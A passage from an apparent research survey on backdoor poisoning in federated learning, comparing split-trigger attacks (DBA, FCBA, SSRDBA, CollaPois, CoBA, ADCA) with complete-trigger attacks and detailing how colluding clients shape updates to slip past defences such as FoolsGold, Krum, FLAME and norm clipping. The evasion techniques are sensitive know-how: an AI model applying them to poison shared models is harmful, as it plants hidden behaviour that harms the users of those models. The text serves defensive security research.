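On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the complete trigger is four white bars near the top left corner of the image, in two rows of two. The bars are one pixel high and four pixels wide, with two-pixel gaps between them. The attackers want the model to read any digit with these bars as a 2.

Each of the four attackers takes one bar. When the server selects an attacker, that attacker stamps its bar on 20 of the 64 images in every training batch and labels them 2. It leaves the other 44 unchanged so the model stays accurate on ordinary digits. It then sends its update, with or without a boost, and the server averages it with the others, so over time the global model learns from all four attackers. To use the backdoor, someone shows the model an image with all four bars, which no client has trained on.

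The same method works for other kinds of data. On CIFAR-10, the bars were six pixels wide and the target class was "bird". In a set of loan records, three attackers each changed two fields that had little influence on the unpoisoned model. Xie and colleagues also divided a four-letter logo and a picture of glasses each into four parts.

Splitting the trigger was expected to have two advantages. Training on a small piece should change a client's update less than training on the whole trigger, which would make the attacker harder to detect. The server combines what different clients have learned, so it might also combine the pieces of the trigger.

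### Four attackers against one

Xie and colleagues divided the image data among 100 clients and the loan records among 51, one for each US state and the District of Columbia. Ten clients took part in each round. In the repeated attack, all the attackers took part in every round. In the single attack, each attacked only once and boosted its update, by a factor of 100 on the image datasets. The server learning rate was 0.1, so each update had a weight of 0.1/10 = 0.01, and every boosted update amounted to replacing the whole model.

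On MNIST, the four attackers took turns in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the lone attacker acted in round 18. The four could not attack in the same round because their boosted updates would add up and move the model too far, ruining its main-task accuracy.

With repeated attacks, the split trigger had a higher ASR than the lone attacker's complete trigger on all four datasets. With single attacks, both worked well at first, but the split backdoor usually faded more slowly. On MNIST, the split backdoor's ASR was still 89% after 50 rounds, compared with 21% for the lone attacker's.

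To make the comparison fair, Xie and colleagues kept the total number of trigger pixels about the same. The lone attacker's batch contained 20 images with all 16 pixels of the trigger, or 320 pixels. The group's four batches together contained 80 images with four trigger pixels each, also 320 pixels. But the group therefore trained on four times as many mislabelled images and sent four malicious updates for every one the lone attacker sent. In the single attack, the group replaced the model four times and the lone attacker only once. The comparison therefore changes both the trigger and the number of attacks.

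An appendix to *DBA* comes closer to separating the two. The lone attacker acted as often as the group but used fewer poisoned examples each time, so the total stayed the same. When Xie and colleagues did this by poisoning a smaller share of each batch, the split trigger did better on MNIST and the loan records, and the lone attacker did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of photos in 200 classes. When they instead gave the lone attacker a smaller dataset for each update, the split trigger lasted longer. They didn't consider this test entirely fair, because one client acted several times while each member of the group acted once. Under plain FedAvg, however, the average doesn't depend on who sent the updates, so four updates from one client should have much the same effect as four from different clients with similar data.

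### Why the split trigger got past RFA and FoolsGold

Xie and colleagues then tested the repeated attack against two defences. On Tiny-ImageNet, RFA's geometric median blocked the lone attacker's backdoor for at least 80 rounds but did not stop the group's. The group's updates were closer to the median on every dataset. On MNIST, their average distances from it ranged from 1.0 to 1.5, compared with 2.6 for the lone attacker's updates.

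On MNIST, FoolsGold was less effective against the group than against the lone attacker, even though it looks for similar updates and so should be better suited to catching a group. By round 30, the group's ASR was 91.55% and the lone attacker's was 2.91%. FoolsGold had given each member of the group almost full weight, for a total of 3.98, compared with 1 for the lone attacker. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the group members' weights to between 0.26 and 0.87, but they still added up to 1.82, more than twice the lone attacker's 0.79.

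Xie and colleagues attribute the success against FoolsGold to this larger total, which comes from having more attackers. Splitting the trigger may also have helped by making the updates less alike. Four attackers with the complete trigger might have sent such similar updates that FoolsGold rejected them all, but the experiment didn't test this case.

With four attackers among 12 clients, the split trigger did better against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Neither attack did well on MNIST or the loan records. Xie and colleagues suggest that honest clients quickly agree on simple tasks, which makes malicious updates stand out. Similarly, RFA and FoolsGold were easier to get past on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet when honest clients' data differed more.

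### Other ways to divide a trigger

When only one attacker holds each piece of the trigger, the model never learns a piece if the server never selects that attacker or the attacker doesn't cooperate. Several later attacks give each attacker more than one piece.

*Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) introduced the full combination backdoor attack, FCBA, which uses every combination of pieces except the complete trigger. Four pieces give four single pieces, six pairs and four sets of three, so FCBA needs 14 attackers. For k pieces, the number is

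2ᵏ − 2

which is 30 attackers for five pieces and 62 for six. *SADBA*, which proposes adaptive pieces instead, criticises both DBA and FCBA because enlarging their triggers for big systems would take exponentially more controlled clients. This is true of FCBA, but DBA needs only one attacker per piece.

After 120 rounds with only benign updates, FCBA's ASR was still 99.5% on MNIST, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. According to *Beyond Traditional Threats*, the GTSRB result was more than 50% above the baseline. However, Lian and colleagues note that the comparison with DBA matches the number of trigger pixels but uses 14 attackers for FCBA and four for DBA. The server selected ten of 100 clients in each round, and the paper doesn't report how many of those ten were attackers.

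SSRDBA (2025) borrows an idea from secret sharing, a way of dividing a secret so that a large enough group can recover it. It arranges n pieces in a ring and gives each of n attackers m neighbouring pieces. Every piece then belongs to m attackers, so the group can lose any m − 1 of them and still hold the whole trigger. Any

n − m + 1

attackers are enough. With four pieces and two per attacker, the group can do without any one member. SSRDBA's experiments favour neither side in an obvious way, because they match the size of the trigger and give SSRDBA fewer attackers than DBA (seven against 12 on two datasets and nine against 16 on the third). They don't measure persistence after the attack ends.

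In SATA, also from 2025, each attacker keeps its own piece of the trigger but sometimes trains on it together with other pieces, so that the model associates them. SATA also controls the norm of the malicious updates and builds up the attack over the first 20 rounds. The experiment used four pieces and five attackers among 50 clients, with ten clients taking part in each round. After 200 rounds of attack and 100 benign rounds, ASR was 86.7% in the best of three runs.

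The fine-grained distributed backdoor attack, published in September 2026, combines finer trigger patterns with aligned updates. The tests used a 10% attacker share against Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean, differential privacy and FedRecover, a method that repairs a model using stored updates from earlier rounds. Lian and colleagues found no figures for the number of attackers per round or for persistence. Because the attack manipulates both the training data and the updates, it is hard to tell from its success how much dividing the trigger helps.

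An attacker can also design the pieces for a particular model. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attack that finds the neuron most sensitive for the target class and optimises the trigger pattern to activate it strongly. Each malicious client then trains only the part of the network from that neuron's layer to the output.

### Networks without a server

In decentralised federated learning, clients exchange models with their neighbours and average them locally. With no central server to combine the pieces of the trigger, each piece has to pass from client to client, and honest clients' training weakens it along the way. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *DBA-DFL* that the split attack did much worse when the attackers were unevenly spread across the network.

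Attackers can't choose their positions, so the proposed attack first estimates how far apart they are. Each attacker trains its model to give one unusual image a wrong label, and the other attackers measure how strongly their own models learn that label. On CIFAR-10, one such image was a shark labelled "ship". A separate model, trained on simulated networks, estimates the distances from these measurements. The attackers then form clusters of near neighbours, and each cluster splits a full copy of the trigger among its members, randomly reassigning the parts every round.

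The tests used 40 clients, including ten attackers in three clusters. The plain split attack had a lower ASR than the attack with the complete trigger, and the clustered version had a higher ASR than both. Clustering gives each part of the network all the pieces of the trigger, and it gives each attacker a larger piece because three or four attackers share a trigger instead of ten. The results don't show which of these helped more.

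### The same attackers with different triggers

Lian and colleagues compared three main arrangements, which they call arms. They added a fourth, arm D, to test overlapping trigger pieces like those in SSRDBA.

| Arm | Number of attackers | What each attacker trains on |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | The complete trigger |
| B | 4 | The complete trigger |
| C | 4 | One piece each |
| D | 4 | Two neighbouring pieces each |

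The difference between B and A measures the effect of more attackers, and the difference between C and B measures the effect of splitting. All arms used the same clients, data and order of selection. Arms B and C also sent the same number of malicious updates, equally weighted and based on the same poisoned images, but each image in arm C showed only a quarter of the trigger. The researchers therefore ran another version of B with the complete trigger on a quarter as many images. No version of B can match arm C in both the number of poisoned images and the total number of trigger pixels.

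The main experiment used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with two kinds of network for each dataset. The trigger was DBA's four bars, and the attackers did not boost their updates. The server selected ten of 100 clients at random in each of 200 rounds, then ran 100 more rounds without attackers. Under this schedule, a single attacker would send 20 updates on average and four would send 80. About 30% of rounds contain exactly one of the four attackers and 5% contain two or more, so the additional attackers mainly made the attacks more frequent. In a second schedule, all four attackers took part in each of 20 rounds, again sending 80 updates in total.

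The study has 875 runs. The main experiment accounts for 510, of which 490 finished, and Lian and colleagues added the other 365 after they knew the main results. They repeated each configuration with five random seeds. Even if all five seeds show an effect in the same direction, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625, just above the usual limit of 0.05, so they report ranges and the number of seeds that agree and do not claim statistical significance. The experiments cover only image patches under FedAvg, so the results may not apply to semantic triggers or text.

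The table shows the average ASR of the complete trigger, in per cent, under random selection. Each cell gives the ASR at the end of the attack, followed by the ASR 100 rounds later. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 are medium-sized image classifiers. The CNN is a small convolutional network, which detects local patterns in an image, and the MLP is a simpler network that connects every pixel to every neuron in its first layer.

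| Dataset and network | A: one attacker, complete trigger | B: four attackers, complete trigger | C: four attackers, split trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5 → 17.2 | 87.0 → 53.2 | 86.4 → 43.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3 → 23.7 | 81.1 → 60.8 | 75.4 → 44.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, CNN | 29.9 → 19.0 | 94.4 → 79.3 | 40.6 → 25.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MLP | 63.9 → 62.3 | 97.8 → 96.1 | 99.4 → 98.2 |
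| MNIST, CNN | 41.5 → 18.4 | 92.0 → 67.3 | 36.0 → 29.0 |
| MNIST, MLP | 86.7 → 81.6 | 99.3 → 97.5 | 100.0 → 100.0 |

Using more attackers raised the attack success rate in every seed of all 30 comparisons, which include the second schedule and some later tests. The average gain ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. The largest gain came from replacing one attacker with 14 on Fashion-MNIST.

Splitting the trigger had a smaller and less consistent effect. It helped the attack slightly on the MLPs, where ASR was already close to 100%. On CIFAR-10, the split backdoor faded faster, and its final ASR was 9.6 points lower on ResNet-18 and 16.5 points lower on VGG-11.

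On the two small CNNs, splitting did lower ASR by more than 50 points at the end of the attack, but mostly because the attackers trained too briefly. Lian and colleagues chose the shortest of two, four and six passes over the attacker's data that brought arm B to 90% ASR. For the small CNNs, this was two passes, often too few for the model to learn from single pieces. With six passes, the best setting for both arms, the split trigger did slightly better than the complete one. After 100 benign rounds, it was 4.9 points ahead on Fashion-MNIST and 8.7 on MNIST, although the MNIST result ranged from 22 points behind to 21 ahead depending on the seed.

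When Lian and colleagues left out the comparisons that gave arm B this advantage, the average effect of splitting ranged from −16.5 to +18.5 points, depending on the layout of the pieces. They varied the length of malicious training for the split trigger only on the small CNNs. On CIFAR-10, arm B never reached 90%, so both arms used six passes. A different length might suit the split trigger better.

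They also repeated DBA's single attack on CIFAR-10, with boosted updates in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. After 100 benign rounds, the split backdoor was 8.5 points ahead of that of a lone attacker who had acted once, which agrees with Xie and colleagues' result. Four attackers who each used the complete trigger were 22.8 points ahead of that lone attacker and beat the split trigger in every seed. A lone attacker who acted four times came within 6.1 points of these four attackers. In this setting, the number of injections explains DBA's advantage, and splitting the trigger reduced it.

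FCBA's combinations helped a little more. Lian and colleagues compared 14 attackers who each used a different combination with 14 who all used the complete trigger. After 100 benign rounds, the combinations were ahead by 9.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on Fashion-MNIST. Using 14 attackers instead of one had added 58.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 83.4 on Fashion-MNIST.

Overlapping pieces made the backdoor last longer. On CIFAR-10 with random selection, arm D kept 13 to 14 points more ASR than arm C after 100 benign rounds. Arm D used half as many trigger pixels as the complete trigger and did about as well.

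### What the model learns from the pieces

The name "distributed backdoor" suggests that the model learns to recognise the pieces only in combination. Xie and colleagues' examples support this, as their poisoned model still classified a handwritten 4 correctly with any single bar and misclassified it as a 2 only when all four bars were present.

Lian and colleagues tested the idea by measuring ASR for all 15 possible sets of one to four bars. By their definition, a model needs the whole trigger if

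ASR(G) ≥ 0.8 and ASR(S) ≤ 0.2 for every smaller set S

where G is the complete trigger. None of their models met this definition. After training on split triggers, the best single piece had a median of 86% of the complete trigger's ASR. After training on the complete trigger, the figure was 19%. In 19 of the 60 split-trained models, one bar alone achieved an ASR of at least 80%, which never happened in arm B.

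A split attack therefore plants several triggers that each work to some extent, and showing them together adds relatively little. This is expected, because every poisoned training image carries one bar and the target label. So a defender who tests only the complete trigger could miss a piece that still works. Lian and colleagues examined 15 published papers that use DBA to test a defence or as a baseline for another attack, and none reported results for single pieces.

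### Pieces in the corners

DBA usually places the bars only a few pixels apart. When Lian and colleagues moved them farther apart on CIFAR-10, the split trigger outperformed the complete one. On ResNet-18, after 100 benign rounds, the split trigger's ASR was 9.6 points below the complete trigger's with the usual layout, 3.8 points above it with the bars eight pixels apart, and 16.6 points above it with one bar in each corner of the image. Moving the bars to the corners raised the split trigger's ASR by 28.5 points but the complete trigger's by only 2.3.

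With the corner layout, the split trigger also led in every seed on three other combinations of data and network. After 100 benign rounds, its lead was 10.0 points on CIFAR-10 with VGG-11, 18.5 on black-and-white CIFAR-10 images and 2.6 on traffic signs. On the small CNNs, the split trigger did much worse in the corners. However, the attackers had again trained for only two passes, and the researchers did not repeat this test with longer training.

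Xie and colleagues had found the opposite. On three image datasets, DBA had a low ASR and faded quickly when the pieces were in the corners. They suggested that convolutional networks, which process small neighbourhoods of an image, could not recognise pieces so far apart as one trigger. This would matter less if each piece worked by itself, as it did in Lian and colleagues' models. Xie and colleagues also tested only a single round of boosted updates from each attacker, while Lian and colleagues' attackers sent ordinary updates over 200 rounds, which may give the model more time to learn each piece.

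It is also unclear why the corners help. Placing the bars there moves them farther apart, but also away from the middle of the picture, where the main object usually is. Xie and colleagues found that triggers near the centre of MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet images did worse than those near the edges. However, moving the complete trigger to the corners helped little in Lian and colleagues' test, so position alone doesn't explain the split trigger's advantage.

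### Defences against complete and split triggers

Norm bounding limits both kinds of attack in the same way, because the ηmM/n limit on how far a group can move the model depends only on the number of attackers and the length of their updates. Lian and colleagues set the bound to the median length of honest updates and added a little Gaussian noise. They tested this and three other defences with random selection and the usual layout. The table shows, in per cent, the ASR at the end of the attack and the share of malicious updates that each defence let through.

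| Dataset and defence | ASR, complete trigger | ASR, split trigger | Updates let through, complete | Updates let through, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, clipping with noise | 66.2 | 2.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Multi-Krum | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, FLAME | 1.7 | 0.8 | 19.1 | 21.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, FLTrust | 2.7 | 2.5 | 20.4 | 21.3 |
| CIFAR-10, clipping with noise | 71.5 | 60.7 | 100 | 100 |
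| CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum | 9.4 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10, FLAME | 27.7 | 8.8 | 21.8 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-10, FLTrust | 20.6 | 6.6 | 63.5 | 58.2 |

On CIFAR-10, clipping with noise stopped neither attack. It lowered ASR from 87.0% to 71.5% for the complete trigger and from 86.4% to 60.7% for the split one. The noise was weak because the researchers chose a level that reduced main-task accuracy by less than one point.

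The split trigger's very low figure on Fashion-MNIST partly reflects a weak attack. These runs used the small CNN and only two passes of malicious training, so the split trigger reached just 40.6% without a defence. But overlapping pieces fell from 94.3% without a defence to 11.8% with clipping and noise, so the defence does seem to work better on Fashion-MNIST when each image carries only part of the trigger. On MNIST, ASR was below 1% for every arm.

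Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust did much better than clipping on both datasets in the table, and splitting the trigger didn't help the attackers get past them. On CIFAR-10, these defences accepted a smaller share of the attackers' updates when the trigger was split than when it was complete. However, the attackers in these tests didn't try to disguise their updates. Lian and colleagues also didn't test RFA or FoolsGold, the defences DBA is known for evading. FoolsGold is the more important omission because it looks for similar updates, and splitting could make the attackers' updates less similar.

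To test repair after training, the server was given 100 clean images, equal to 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Fine-pruning and further training on these images left ASR above 80% in every case. Neural Cleanse, followed by retraining, reduced ASR considerably but lowered main-task accuracy by about six to ten points.

| CIFAR-10 model and layout | Complete trigger, before → after Neural Cleanse | Split trigger, before → after Neural Cleanse |
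|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, usual layout | 87.0 → 20.9 | 86.4 → 11.7 |
| VGG-11, usual layout | 81.1 → 27.7 | 75.4 → 19.0 |
| ResNet-18, corners | 85.7 → 35.4 | 92.7 → 58.4 |

Neural Cleanse didn't remove the complete trigger and leave a single piece working in any model. When ASR for the complete trigger fell below 20%, every single piece had an ASR below 50%. With the bars in the corners, the split backdoor was harder to remove than the complete one. Its ASR was 7.1 points higher before the repair and 23.0 points higher afterwards, with a lead in every seed. Lian and colleagues don't know why. A defence that passes a test against DBA's usual layout may therefore do worse against the same pieces in the corners.

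## Coordinating the updates that attackers submit

Attackers who all train on the complete trigger can still coordinate what they send to the server. They can divide one large update among themselves, aim all their updates at the same backdoored model, or make each update resemble an honest one. These methods partly conflict, because updates that push the model in the same direction also resemble one another.

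### Dividing one update

Suppose a backdoor needs a total contribution of (6, 8), which has length 10, and the server clips any update longer than 3 down to length 3. If a lone attacker sends (6, 8), the server shrinks it to (1.8, 2.4). Four attackers can each send (1.5, 2), which has length 2.5, so the server leaves their updates unchanged and they add up to (6, 8). In general, m updates of length L/m that point in the same direction have a sum of length L.

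That sum would fail the same check, but the server can't measure it without knowing who the attackers are. Coordination lets a group reach the ηmM/n limit but not exceed it, so three attackers could contribute at most 9 of the 10.

The drawback is that FoolsGold reduces the weight of clients whose updates are similar, and these four are identical. If m updates all have the maximum length M and every pair has a cosine similarity of c, their sum has length

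M · √(m + m(m − 1)c)

With M = 3, identical updates (c = 1) need four attackers to reach length 10, while updates at right angles (c = 0) need 12. With its standard setting, FoolsGold gives nearly full weight to a client whose highest similarity to any other client is below about 0.38. At that similarity, five attackers reach 10.6, so in this example the group needs only one extra member to disguise its coordination.

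However, the five attackers have to take part in the same round, because each update has a sideways part that the other four cancel. If the server selects one attacker alone, its update of length 3 has a component of only about 2.1 in the intended direction, and the sideways part stays in the model. When the server selects clients at random and few of them are attackers, the group would usually do better to align its updates and accept the risk of looking alike.

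### Hiding within honest variation

Attackers can also try to look like honest clients. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) studies this in distributed training, where a server spreads one training job over many machines. All the machines have data from the same distribution and take part in every round.

The attackers first train honestly on their own machines and calculate the mean and standard deviation of each parameter across the results. Because all the machines have similar data, these figures also describe the honest machines' updates, so the attackers don't need to see those updates. They then train a backdoored model, keep every parameter within a narrow range around its mean, and all submit the same result.

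A simplified calculation shows why this gets past Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbours. Suppose the model has a million parameters and honest values of each one have a standard deviation of 0.001. The small deviations in an honest update add up to a distance of about 1 from the average update, and two honest updates are about 1.41 apart. A malicious update that stays within a fifth of a standard deviation on every parameter is at most 0.2 from the average and about 1.02 from a typical honest update. Because it is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, Krum selects it over them. The trimmed mean has a similar problem, because the malicious values lie near the middle for each parameter and the server discards honest values on either side.

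In the backdoor test, 12 of 51 machines were malicious and used this range of a fifth of a standard deviation. The trigger was a bright five-by-five-pixel square in the top left corner of the image, and the target was class 0. Baruch and colleagues tested Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan, which uses Krum repeatedly to select updates and then takes their trimmed mean. The table shows results in per cent.

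| Server's rule | ASR, MNIST | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Main-task accuracy, MNIST | Main-task accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 36.9 | 7.3 | 96.0 | 59.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 100 | 80.7 | 95.3 | 55.6 |
| Krum | 100 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 52.5 |
| Bulyan | 99.9 | 84.3 | 95.3 | 51.9 |

Without an attack, main-task accuracy was 96.1% on MNIST and 59.6% on CIFAR-10. The attack therefore lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by four to eight points under the three filters, a drop that a server might not notice if it didn't know what accuracy to expect.

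Plain averaging did best because the 39 honest updates diluted the malicious ones. Averaging isn't safe in general, since a wider range on MNIST gave an attack success rate of 100% while main-task accuracy stayed at 95.6%. An attacker who knows the server's rule can choose a range that works against it.

Baruch and colleagues did not test norm bounding. A bound near the length of honest updates would probably leave the malicious ones unchanged, because random variation makes individual honest updates longer than their average. But the server would then average all the updates, so the first row of the table is a better guide to the result than the other three. *A Little Is Enough* shows that small updates can defeat filters that discard outliers, but not that equally small updates are enough to plant a backdoor in a clipped average.

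The method also depends on how representative the attackers' own machines are. Baruch and colleagues argue that differences between clients' data make attacks easier by undermining the assumption behind the defences. But those differences also make the attackers' estimates less reliable, especially when the group has only a few clients.

### Aiming at one backdoored model

CollaPois, which Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, requires little communication. The attackers pool the data on their compromised clients, train one backdoored model X and give every compromised client a copy. Whenever the server selects one of these clients, it sends

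ψ(X − wₜ)

where ψ is a random number, between 0.9 and 1 in the main experiments. The formula is that of Cao and Gong's MPAF attack, but with a backdoored model as the destination and no enormous scaling factor. (Lai and colleagues' formula for the server subtracts the clients' updates, which would push the global model away from X. Presumably they meant to add them.)

If attackers train on mislabelled examples, their updates differ from one another about as much as honest clients' updates do, because each attacker has different data. In CollaPois, every malicious update points towards the same model, X, so the malicious updates reinforce one another while honest updates partly cancel. The malicious updates also become shorter as the global model approaches X, so the server clips them less.

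Lai and colleagues derive a minimum attacker share from how far honest updates diverge from malicious ones. If the angle between them has mean μ and standard deviation σ, in radians, and ψ lies between a and b, the share must be at least

(2 − σ² − μ²) / (a + b + 2 − σ² − μ²)

With ψ between 0.9 and 1 and a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the formula gives 31% for a mean angle of 60 degrees, 12% for 75 degrees and 1% for 80 degrees. Just above 80 degrees, the result becomes negative. The formula appears to replace the cosine of an angle β with 1 − β²/2, which is inaccurate for large angles, and honest updates can be nearly at right angles to one another. In the theorem, a round is successful if the global model ends up closer to X, which doesn't guarantee a working backdoor. The theorem supports the idea that scattered honest updates help the attackers, but it can't establish that 1% is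 enough.

The experiments used FEMNIST, with 3,400 clients, and a dataset of tweets, with 5,600 clients. The server drew 1% of the clients at random in each round, and the attackers controlled 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of all clients. When they control 1%, an average FEMNIST round contains 0.34 attackers. About 71% of rounds contain none, and only 5% contain two or more. The attackers therefore rarely submit updates in the same round, and their advantage comes from sending updates in successive rounds that move the model toward the same target. A single attacker selected equally often could do the same.

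With 1% attackers and no defence, the average ASR on FEMNIST was about 91%. Average ASR was only slightly higher when data was most uneven across clients (83.3%) than when it was most even (79.9%). Lai and colleagues count all test inputs when calculating ASR, including those already in the target class. This matters little on FEMNIST, which has many classes, but a failed attack on tweets labelled either positive or negative would still score about 50%.

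CollaPois is one of the few attacks tested against norm bounding with a small share of attackers. The defences tested also include Krum, differential privacy and the robust learning rate, and the main result is for robust training in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of norm bounding. With 0.5% of clients compromised (17 on FEMNIST or 28 for the tweets), the backdoor worked more than 70% of the time on 15% of the honest clients. Success rates can differ between clients because some of the methods tested adapt the global model to each client's data. The result shows serious harm to some users, but the backdoor may have been much weaker for the other 85%, because Lai and colleagues report the clients with the highest sum of main-task accuracy and ASR.

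The random factor ψ is meant to make malicious updates harder to recognise, but it changes only their length, so two attackers selected in the same round send updates with a cosine similarity of exactly 1. Lai and colleagues found that malicious and honest updates formed similar angles with a sample of clean updates. FoolsGold instead compares clients' accumulated updates with each other. It could detect the similarity even if the attackers took part in different rounds, provided the global model had not moved much in between. Lian and colleagues do not include FoolsGold in their list of defences for CollaPois.

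### Shrinking each update but keeping the sum

In 2024, Alharbi, Guo and Yu proposed an attack that targets the norm check more directly. According to Lian and colleagues, the attackers adjust their updates so that each one becomes shorter but the sum stays the same.

Suppose two attackers have trained on different data and want to send (3, 4) and (3, −4). Both updates have length 5, and their sum is (6, 0). A server with a norm bound of 3 would clip them to (1.8, 2.4) and (1.8, −2.4), which add up to only (3.6, 0). If the attackers first remove the parts that cancel, each sends (3, 0). The server leaves both updates unchanged because their length is within the bound, and the sum is (6, 0) again.

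This is the reverse of the trick for evading FoolsGold, in which attackers add sideways parts that cancel in the sum. Here they remove those parts, which raises their cosine similarity from −0.28 to 1. A norm bound and a similarity check therefore each make the other harder to evade, and a tighter bound leaves attackers less room to evade both. Attackers can shrink their updates only so far, because if the sum of m updates has length L, at least one of them must have length L/m or more.

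The main tests used 40 clients on three datasets and 80 on a fourth. A fifth of the clients were malicious, and every client took part in every round. The attack ran for the last 100 of 600 rounds. Alharbi and colleagues tested the geometric median, the robust learning rate, and norm clipping combined with noise. In their survey, Lian and colleagues record which defences each study tested, but caution that a listed test doesn't mean the defence worked or failed.

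Full participation makes this coordination much easier. With eight attackers among 40 clients and 12 clients per round, all eight would take part in the same round only about once in 155,000 rounds, so adjustments agreed in advance would rarely cancel. Alharbi and colleagues use a malicious coordinator who exchanges information with the attackers in every round. They also tested participation rates down to 30%. As Lian and colleagues point out, this coordination requires a separate communication channel and attackers who take part at the same time, both of which take considerable resources in a real network.

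Cooperative DBA, a related attack from 2022, splits a trigger among attackers, then rotates and scales their updates to evade FLAME, a defence that groups updates by direction. FLAME detected fewer of these updates, but the experiment included four attackers among the ten clients in every round.

Checks on the combined update or the model's behaviour should be less vulnerable to such adjustments, because the attackers leave the sum of their updates unchanged. Lian and colleagues note that researchers have hardly tested these checks against sum-preserving attacks. The checks may also reduce main-task accuracy or require trusted data.

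### Choosing the trigger and the updates together

The attacks described so far use a fixed trigger. In CerP, a 2023 attack, and its extended version, CoBA, the attackers optimise a shared trigger along with their local models. This can help under a norm bound, because a trigger that the model already responds to slightly needs a smaller parameter change than an arbitrary one.

CoBA adds two penalties to the attackers' training objective. One discourages a malicious model from drifting far from the global model, and the other discourages the attackers' models from resembling one another. Projected gradient descent also keeps the changes within a set distance. The differing updates can still support the same backdoor because the attackers use the same trigger.

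In CoBA's default experiment, 20% of the clients are attackers, which is 20 times the largest share in the CollaPois experiments. On image tasks, the server draws ten of 100 clients at random each round, so a round includes two attackers on average. In one version, they attack only when the backdoor has weakened below a set level. Lian and colleagues report that they tested 15 defences and that ASR stayed above 60% for 100 rounds after the attack stopped. Their summary doesn't break the results down by defence, so we can't tell from it how much clipping helped.

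*ADCA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends coordination between attackers to federated self-supervised learning, where clients train an encoder on unlabelled images. The encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of features, and a classifier is later trained on these features. The attackers train the encoder to give triggered images features like those of the target class, while keeping the features of clean images close to those the global model produces.

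The attackers also exchange model updates and combine them in a weighted average. They calculate the weights with an attention mechanism, which scores how strongly each attacker's update relates to the others' and to the previous global model. Each attacker then starts its next round of training from the group's combined model instead of the server's global model. This keeps honest updates from diluting the backdoor at the start of every round.

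In the main set-up, five of the 25 clients were malicious, and the server picked ten clients at random in each of 25 rounds. About 30% of rounds would contain at least three attackers. With an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, ASR was 92.8% under FLAME and 93.1% under FLTrust. The strongest defence was EmInspector, which examines the features that clients' encoders produce to identify suspicious clients. It reduced ASR to 51.4%, and to between 45% and 51% on the other two datasets.

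Wang and colleagues did not test plain norm bounding, but ADCA succeeded against FLAME, which clips updates to the median length. This suggests that a median bound alone would not have stopped the attack. However, starting from the group's own model could make the malicious updates unusually long. Testing several fixed bounds would show whether this matters.

ADCA also splits its trigger, so its results don't isolate the benefit of coordinating updates. Wang and colleagues tested ADCA without each component, but their table and text disagree. In the table, ASR falls from 96.3% to 69.6% without the exchange of updates and to 87.2% without the split trigger. In the text, the two lower figures are swapped. If the table is right, coordinating updates raises ASR more than splitting the trigger does.

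### When attackers want different things

Attackers don't strengthen one another if their goals conflict. Suppose three attackers each send an update of length M. If all three want the same backdoor and align their updates, the updates add up to length 3M. If they want different backdoors and their updates are at right angles to one another, each backdoor gets only M. If the updates point 120 degrees apart in a plane, they cancel completely.

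Attackers can also interfere with each other when each tries to control the whole model. In *Power to the Clients*, Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri (2025) study "dictator" clients, which try to erase every other client's contribution while preserving their own. A dictator keeps a private copy of the model as it would be if only that client had trained it. In every round, it sends a correction that moves the global model back to that copy, plus its own next training step.

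This works for one dictator, but two who act independently both correct the full difference. If their private models are A and B, and the ordinary training steps are small, their update rules imply

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (A − wₜ) + (B − wₜ) = A + B − wₜ

If a parameter starts at 2.0 and two dictators have private values of 2.6 and 3.0, the next global value is 3.6 and the one after that is 2.0 again, so the model alternates between two values that neither dictator wants. With three dictators, the overshoot doubles every round. Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri avoid this by having cooperating dictators share one private model and divide the correction by the number of dictators, just as colluding attackers divide a boosted update. A norm bound would limit the overshoot, but also each dictator's ability to erase the others' work.

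Even attackers under common control can interfere with one another. In *Act in Collusion*, Liu, Man and colleagues (2024) gave three malicious clients different triggers and target classes in a test on traffic signs. Each trigger was a white block in a different corner of the image, and the clients attacked in different rounds. When the model learned a new backdoor, the attack success rate of an earlier one often dropped sharply.

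The proposed attack, DMBA, uses a replay step to guide the malicious clients' training so that their updates conflict less. It also uses triggers that combine colour channels with frequency patterns, which makes the backdoors easier for the model to tell apart. Liu and colleagues report an attack success rate above 80% for every backdoor, while the rates for some backdoors planted with existing methods fell below 50% or almost to zero.

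DMBA's tests include clipping only as part of three larger defences. DP-FedAvg clips updates and adds noise, ClippedClustering adjusts the clipping threshold and then groups similar updates, and SignGuard filters updates by the signs of their parameters. Liu and colleagues conclude that DMBA can evade all three. Because none of these defences is a norm bound alone, the tests don't show how much of the three backdoors would survive if each attacker could contribute no more than M per round.

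## Generating data that resembles other users' data

Colluding attackers can pool real data, but a single malicious client may have very little. Suppose it has only photos of dogs. The attacker can't train the model to mislabel cats without pictures of cats, and training on dogs alone would make the model worse at recognising everything else. The update would also differ from those of clients with more varied photos, making it easier to detect for a server that compares updates. If the attacker could generate convincing pictures of the missing classes, it could mislabel some and train on the rest with correct labels, so that the model stays accurate and the update looks more like the others.

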